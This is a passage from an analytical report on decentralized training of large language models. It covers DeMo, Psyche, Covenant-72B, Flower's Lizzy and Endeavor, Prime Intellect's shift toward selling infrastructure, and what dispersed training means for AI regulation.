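| DeMo, 16 values per block | 55 MB | 47% | 53% | 70% |
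| DeMo, 2 values per block | 6.9 MB | 44% | 51% | 69% |
| DeMo, 1 value per block | 3.4 MB | 41% | 52% | 69% |

DeMo's lead over AdamW is probably partly due to AdamW's settings. When the researchers tuned AdamW thoroughly on the smaller model, it beat DeMo over the same number of steps. DeMo did better than DiLoCo at similar levels of compression, but DeMo's own developers ran that comparison, on a small model with eight nodes.

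DeMo also scales poorly because every node must download the messages of all the others, so the download grows with each new participant. With 32 values per block, a node uploads 128 times fewer values than in ordinary training, but with eight nodes it downloads only 16 times fewer. At 128 nodes, DeMo would no longer reduce downloads at all. Peng and colleagues recommend it for linking a small number of data centers, which is a more modest use than training across a worldwide network of volunteers.

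*DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from the University of Southern Denmark, adapts DeMo to models too large for one GPU. It splits the model within each node and compresses only the traffic between nodes. The study then compares this version of DeMo with DiLoCo and with sending a random selection of values.

On a language model with 1 billion parameters, every version of DeMo reached a lower loss than standard AdamW, while every version of DiLoCo reached a higher loss. DeMo also performed best in image classification, though DiLoCo came close when it synchronized often. Random selection performed best in translation. It also saves nodes from sending the selected positions, because they can work them out from a shared random seed. From and colleagues also found that sending only signs improved training, which supports Nous's choice in Psyche.

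The language-model test used only two nodes, for 10,000 steps, over 200 Gbps links. It supports DeMo as a training method but provides little evidence of how well DeMo works over the internet. The DiLoCo versions also synchronized much more often than DeepMind's, which did so every 500 steps.

### Psyche

In May 2025, Nous Research released Psyche, the network that runs DisTrO. A program on the Solana blockchain coordinates each run and divides it into epochs of, for example, 500 steps. The program waits until enough nodes have connected, then gives them time to download the model. During training, the nodes send their results directly to one another because a blockchain could not carry that much data. At the end of the epoch, some nodes save the model, and others may leave or join.

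The program picks some nodes as witnesses, which report whose results have arrived. They keep the reports short by using Bloom filters, compact tables that never omit an item that was added but occasionally indicate one that was not. A witness report can show that a node sent something without showing that it did the training correctly.

To verify training work, Psyche has several nodes repeat it and compares their results. Two honest nodes will not match exactly, because GPUs round numbers differently and DisTrO leaves each node with a slightly different model. Psyche therefore needs a limit on how much difference to accept. A limit that is too strict will reject honest nodes, while one that is too loose will let an attacker steer the model a little at every step. Nous Research called practical verification an open problem when it launched the network. Verification was easier for Prime Intellect's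 INTELLECT-2, because contributors only generated text and Prime Intellect's own cluster did all the training.

### Consilience and its successors

Psyche's first model was Consilience, with 40 billion parameters. Nous planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens, using approved participants. According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), the checkpoint from this first run had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the plan. In the paper's tests, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and did worse than INTELLECT-1, a model a quarter of its size, on all seven benchmarks. These results cannot all be attributed to DisTrO, because Nous had deliberately chosen broad data over data that raises test scores, and had left out the usual final phase of training on high-quality text.

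In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research said the run had proved that large models could be trained over the internet, and that it was now "moving from provability to performance". It planned to use Psyche first for small experiments on mixtures of training data, and also to fine-tune Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from the Chinese company ByteDance. A list of Psyche's models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, includes at least six from these experiments, each with 4 billion parameters.

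That second plan led to Hermes 4.3, which Nous trained twice, once conventionally and once on 24 Psyche nodes. According to *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the Psyche run processed 144,000 tokens per second and lost no time to communication, and its model outperformed the conventional one. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be chance, but the comparison is more direct than any available for INTELLECT-1 or Consilience. However, both runs were fine-tuning, and ByteDance had already done the much larger job of pre-training.

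### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI, rather than Prime Intellect or Nous Research, had carried out the largest pre-training run over the internet by March 2026. With researchers from the Mila institute in Montreal, it trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens. The run was permissionless, so anyone could join if they had at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, a requirement that ruled out home computers.

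The training method, SparseLoCo, combines DiLoCo and DeMo. Nodes take 30 inner steps, as in DiLoCo, then send only the largest parts of the outer gradient and carry the rest forward, as in DeMo but without the cosine transform. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a node sends 64, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This is 146 times less data than sending the whole block at 32 bits per number. Because nodes send only once every 30 steps, they send about 4,400 times less in total than if they sent every number at 32 bits after each step.

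In each round, the nodes computed for 20 minutes and communicated for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads, but this does not fit their other figures. A compressed update for this model is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them in 70 seconds takes more than 4 Gbps. The reported speeds would fit if they were in megabytes per second, in which case the run needed much faster connections than most homes have.

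A system called Gauntlet pays participants and decides whose updates count, and it keeps records on the Bittensor blockchain. To check a node's update without repeating the training, a validator applies it to the model and measures whether predictions improve on a small sample of text. The validator also compares the improvement on text assigned to that node with the improvement on other text. If predictions improve more on the other text, the node has probably copied someone else's work, and its score falls. The system also rescales unusually large updates so that no participant can dominate the average. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round and 16.9 of those updates were used. At least 70 different participants contributed over the run.

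### Distance from the frontier

The table compares the three pre-training runs with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a centrally trained model from 2023. Computation is estimated at six operations per parameter per token, a standard approximation. The MMLU scores are from Lidin and colleagues, who gave the models no worked examples, so INTELLECT-1's score is lower than in its own report.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who could take part | MMLU |
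|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | Meta only | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B with little more than half the computation, though it scored lower on HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). It also had the benefit of newer training data, so the result does not show that decentralized training is more efficient.

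Epoch AI estimated the thousandfold gap to the frontier in December 2025, when Covenant-72B was still in training. The finished model does not change the estimate much, since Epoch AI had already put the largest decentralized runs at up to 6 × 10²³ operations. It also calculated that the computation used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 did about 16 months earlier, which is roughly fivefold growth a year, about the same as for frontier models.

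Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be less of an obstacle than finding enough machines. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about 40 times Covenant-72B's total. A network with as much invested in equipment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, might reach 3 × 10²⁷, enough for a frontier model in 2025. Epoch AI thinks decentralized projects are unlikely to gather frontier-scale computing power this decade.

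## What does each group release, and why does it want decentralization?

Prime Intellect and Nous Research let anyone download their main models. Flower Labs released its first commercial model for download but not its second, and Google has published its training methods but not the models it tested them on. The groups want decentralization for different reasons. Flower stresses private data and European independence, Nous wants public access and resistance to censorship, and Google wants reliability and fuller use of its hardware. Prime Intellect began with a plan for shared ownership and now mainly sells training infrastructure.

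### What outsiders can get

A developer can release a model's training code, weights or training data. Others can use the code to run the same method and the weights to use and adapt the finished model. They also need the data to repeat the training or check what the model learned from.

| | Flower Labs | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Framework open source (Apache 2.0) | Open source | Psyche code open source | Methods published; no code announced for Decoupled DiLoCo |
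| Weights | Lizzy open (Apache 2.0); Endeavor private | Open | Open | None announced for the Decoupled DiLoCo test models |
| Data | Lizzy's full mix not released | INTELLECT-3's datasets released | Public datasets in Psyche's small experiments | Public text in the first DiLoCo paper |
| Who may join a run | Members of a federation | Outsiders for INTELLECT-1 and 2, not for INTELLECT-3 | Approved participants at first | Google's own sites |
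| Who controls the result | Lizzy: anyone with a copy; Endeavor: Flower sets the terms | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy | Google |

The Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and sell a work if they keep its copyright and licence notices. Prime Intellect's most complete release is its latest large model. According to *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the company published the weights, training frameworks, datasets, practice environments and evaluations.

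A published method can spread even if its inventor doesn't release the code. Before its INTELLECT-1 training run, Prime Intellect wrote OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of Google's DiLoCo, as it explains in the run's launch post, *INTELLECT–1*.

### Lizzy 7B

Flower released Lizzy, a 7-billion-parameter model for British users, in April 2026. Lizzy scored 67.9% on MMLU, while Photon's model of the same size had scored about as well as guessing. If Flower trained Lizzy over the internet, Lizzy would be the company's best evidence that its methods can produce a useful model.

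Flower has not clearly said that it used decentralized training for Lizzy. In its launch post, *Lizzy-7B*, the company writes that the model draws on years of research into training across distributed systems, which describes Flower's expertise rather than how it trained this model. According to Summify's *AI Dev 26 x SF*, a machine-written summary of a talk by Daniel Beutel, Flower trained Lizzy with SuperGrid Frontier, its decentralized training pipeline, which can reduce communication up to 1,000-fold. Flower's launch post, product page and documentation do not confirm this, and they do not give the number of training sites or their owners.

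Flower's *Lizzy Training and Evaluation* describes four training stages: pre-training on public text and code, fine-tuning on examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Flower did not need federated learning to keep the pre-training text private, because it was public.

Flower also thanks Arcee, a developer of open models, and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo team for work it built on. Strikesure5555, a pseudonymous developer who adapted Lizzy for Apple computers, found in *Lizzy-7B-mlx-bf16* that Lizzy's architecture is close to that of OLMo 3, the institute's open model. This does not show that Flower started from OLMo's trained weights, since two models can share an architecture without sharing weights.

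### Endeavor

In June 2026, Flower still described its models as "open-weight releases" in its *Flower Model Documentation*. But it distributes the model files privately for Endeavor 1.0, launched that September, and its successor, Endeavor 1.1. Organizations must request access, and can then use a service run by Flower or install the model on their own machines.

In *Endeavor*, the model's documentation, Flower says it built the model on unnamed "leading open-weight models". It added British knowledge from Lizzy and new abilities through further pre-training, later-stage training and "model integration". Flower does not say it used decentralized training for any of this.

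Flower Labs still uses part of the federated approach, but to evaluate Endeavor rather than to train it. Companies contribute tasks to FlowerBench, a private benchmark, and run them on their own systems, so their documents stay where they are. Flower Labs receives the results with sensitive details removed and uses them to guide further training.

Endeavor 1.1 scored 94.4% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Flower lists 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.5% for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Flower warns that the scores come from different testers and settings. Flower has not named Endeavor's base models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the performance it added.

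### Collective-1

In March 2025, Flower announced a model called Collective-1 with Vana, a network through which people pool personal data and earn money from it. Users would contribute data such as messages, sleep records and locations, and Flower's software would train the model on it without collecting it in one place. Vana promised that contributors would keep control of their data and own the model together. Vana's founder, Anna Kazlauskas, described it as a 7-billion-parameter model using private data from over a million users, in a post that Raymond reproduced in *Vana announces first Collective Owned AI model*. The goal was 100 million users.

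The companies do not appear to have released the model's weights. Flower's documentation lists Lizzy as the first model in its program and Endeavor as the second, and does not mention Collective-1.

The promise also left practical questions open. If a contributor later withdraws, the model does not automatically forget what it learned from their data. Shared ownership needs rules for dividing income and making decisions. Vana described rewards for people who contribute data but did not say how it would calculate each person's share of the model.

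### Flower's case: private data and independence

Flower mainly argues that most of the world's data will never be public. According to Summify's summary, Beutel estimated that the web holds about 15 trillion tokens of public English text, while private collections hold about 2,000 trillion. Flower wants to reach the private text through federated learning. Flower Labs (2025) adds that smaller, scattered clusters could cut infrastructure costs, withstand hardware failures and use power where it is cheap.

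Flower has built tools for this purpose, including SuperGrid, a platform for setting up federations. *Announcing Flower SuperGrid* (Ng, 2025) compares it to GitHub, where programmers share and jointly edit code. Each organization connects its own node and can refuse a task. In the talk, Beutel gave the example of researchers who analyzed records from more than 250,000 primary-care patients without pooling the records.

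The patient project supports federated analysis, but the case for training language models this way is weaker. Photon's researchers used public text, as did Flower when it pre-trained Lizzy, so their models aren't evidence that private text would produce a better one. Beutel's figures also measure how much data exists, not how useful it is, and many private records may be repetitive or of little interest outside the organization that holds them.

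The company's second argument is political. Tech.eu reports that Nicholas Lane told the Times that Europe should not have to "rent its intelligence indefinitely" from a few American companies. Endeavor's customers gain some independence because they can run the model themselves and decide when to update it. But that independence comes from private installation, so Flower could offer the same with a model it had trained in a single data center.

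The base models may also come from abroad. Besides Kimi K3, the open-weight models in Flower's comparison include Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company Nvidia. Flower has not said whether Endeavor uses either. If it does, European customers would control their own copies but still depend on foreign developers for new base models.

### Prime Intellect: from shared ownership to selling infrastructure

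Prime Intellect (2024) started with a four-step plan: gather computing power from around the world, develop distributed training, train open models together, and launch a "protocol for collective ownership". People who contributed hardware, money or code would own part of the resulting models and help govern them. The company would fund the models through "programmable licenses".

Prime Intellect's founders wrote that power over AI "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". In *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*, Vincent Weisser told Rowe (2024) that researchers who wanted to build open models needed a third option because universities lacked computing power and the large companies worked in secret.

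Openness and shared ownership are hard to combine. If anyone may use the weights for free, users have no reason to pay the owners, and contributors get little that everyone else doesn't also get. Charging for use requires a licence that restricts what people do with the weights, so the model is no longer fully open. Prime Intellect has kept the openness, and the titles on its blog up to early June 2026 include many releases of models, data and tools but no launch of an ownership scheme.

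The company has also changed how it presents itself. When it raised $15 million in early 2025, the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, in *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025), described it as building a "peer-to-peer protocol" for collectively made AI. By April 2026, the company's announcement of that round, *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025), described a "compute and infrastructure platform" and did not mention a protocol or collective ownership.

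Axios (2026) reported that Prime Intellect raised another $130 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $1 billion. Radical Ventures led the round, and the investment arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell took part. In *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, the company reported more than 6,000 customers and annualized revenue above $100 million.

Customers mostly adapt existing open models on GPU clusters that Prime Intellect manages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026). They can also rent capacity from more than 50 data centers to run the finished models. For example, the corporate card company Ramp trained a 35-billion-parameter model to find answers in spreadsheets. Prime Intellect says Ramp's model beat Anthropic's much more general Opus model at this task.

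Prime Intellect now advertises with the slogan "Own Your Intelligence", meaning that a company owns the model it pays to train. In 2024, Prime Intellect used ownership to mean that contributors would share a model.

Prime Intellect explains its new direction by arguing that pre-training concentrated advanced AI in a few laboratories, while reinforcement learning now lets many companies improve models for their own work. This is plausible, since adapting a model costs far less than pre-training one. But Prime Intellect's customers then depend on whoever releases good base models, and many also depend on its servers. The company reduces their dependence on its servers by publishing its main training tools, Verifiers and Prime-RL, which a customer with enough GPUs could run elsewhere.

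### Nous Research: public access and resistance to censorship

Nous has the most openly political aims. In *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, it argues that the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "cannot be left solely in the hands of a few corporations". It wants to train models on idle GPUs around the world, from gaming cards to data-center chips, and to make the training "censorship-resistant".

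Psyche's coordinator runs on a blockchain, which is central to this aim. If a company hosted the coordinator, a court or a cloud provider could stop a run by shutting down one server. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research describes its runs as having "no human intermediary".

In practice, Nous screened the first providers of computing power and asked other interested providers to get in touch. It called this temporary, and had good reason to screen while it could not verify strangers' work. But as long as a company approves the participants, a government can pressure that company.

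Governments could also target the owners of the machines, since a few identifiable suppliers are easier to stop than thousands of volunteers. Nous used computers from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster for an early DisTrO test with a 15-billion-parameter model.

Nous has done better on public access. People can download its Hermes models and Psyche's code, and follow training runs on a public dashboard. It also named the public datasets it was mixing for Psyche's small experiments, including FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, though it said more would follow.

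### Google: reliability and scattered hardware

Douillard presents Google's Decoupled DiLoCo as a solution to engineering problems, and Google makes no argument about who should control AI. The method limits the damage from hardware failures and lets Google use spare chips wherever they are. It also lets Google combine old chips with new ones, which is useful because new chips do not reach every site at once.

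In a simulation with eight data centers, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism. Google owns the machines, so it does not have to recruit strangers, verify their work or share ownership.

Decoupled DiLoCo could even strengthen the largest companies, because a company with many data centers can use it to combine them into a larger training system than any one site could support. Small developers can use the same techniques, but Google has far more hardware to connect.

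### What dispersed training means for regulation

Large data centers are easy to find because they need a lot of power, land and chips. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for monitoring AI therefore assume that advanced training will stay in such places. If thousands of small sites could do the same work, regulators would have much more trouble tracking it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a similar concern in his newsletter when INTELLECT-2 began training, writing that much AI policy assumes only a few organizations can gather enough computing power for powerful systems (Clark, 2025). He predicted a decentralized training run for a model with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Covenant-72B was in training that month.

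In a 2025 paper on AI governance, Kryś and colleagues warn that developers could avoid rules by splitting a training run among sites, which they call compute structuring. For example, if developers had to report sites with more than 10,000 chips, one could place 8,000 at each of five sites and use 40,000 without reporting any. Kryś and colleagues also warn that dispersed runs could be harder to detect and shut down, and could spread advanced capabilities to more groups. They argue that export controls on chips would remain useful, and they recognize possible benefits of decentralized training, including access to private data and less concentration of power.

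A rule can instead apply to the total computation used to train a model, wherever it took place. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Splitting up the run does not avoid this threshold, but it could make a violation harder to discover. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that much computation. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak would reach the threshold in about seven weeks, though many volunteers' machines would be unsuitable for training a large model.

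The party responsible for a training run can still be identifiable when the machines are spread out. Google remains accountable for a run across four of its regions, and Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI are all known organizers. A permissionless run with no organizer would be much harder to regulate. It would also be harder to stop if the model proved dangerous, for the same reason that it would resist censorship.

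Regulators who watch only large training sites could miss important work even if nobody did decentralized pre-training. INTELLECT-2 and Hermes 4.3 both started from Chinese companies' open-weight models. Improving such a model takes much less computation than training one from scratch, so it attracts less attention.

Supporters of decentralization see it as a check on the largest companies, and they can take some encouragement from how chips are distributed. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, and that the largest data centers each held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Computing power is therefore spread across many sites, though those sites may still belong to a few companies.

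Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects will reach the frontier this decade, but it expects them not to trail very far behind as chips and training methods improve. If the projects keep releasing their weights, the public could get larger open models than it otherwise would. Governments that regulate AI only through large data centers would have little control over how those models are trained.
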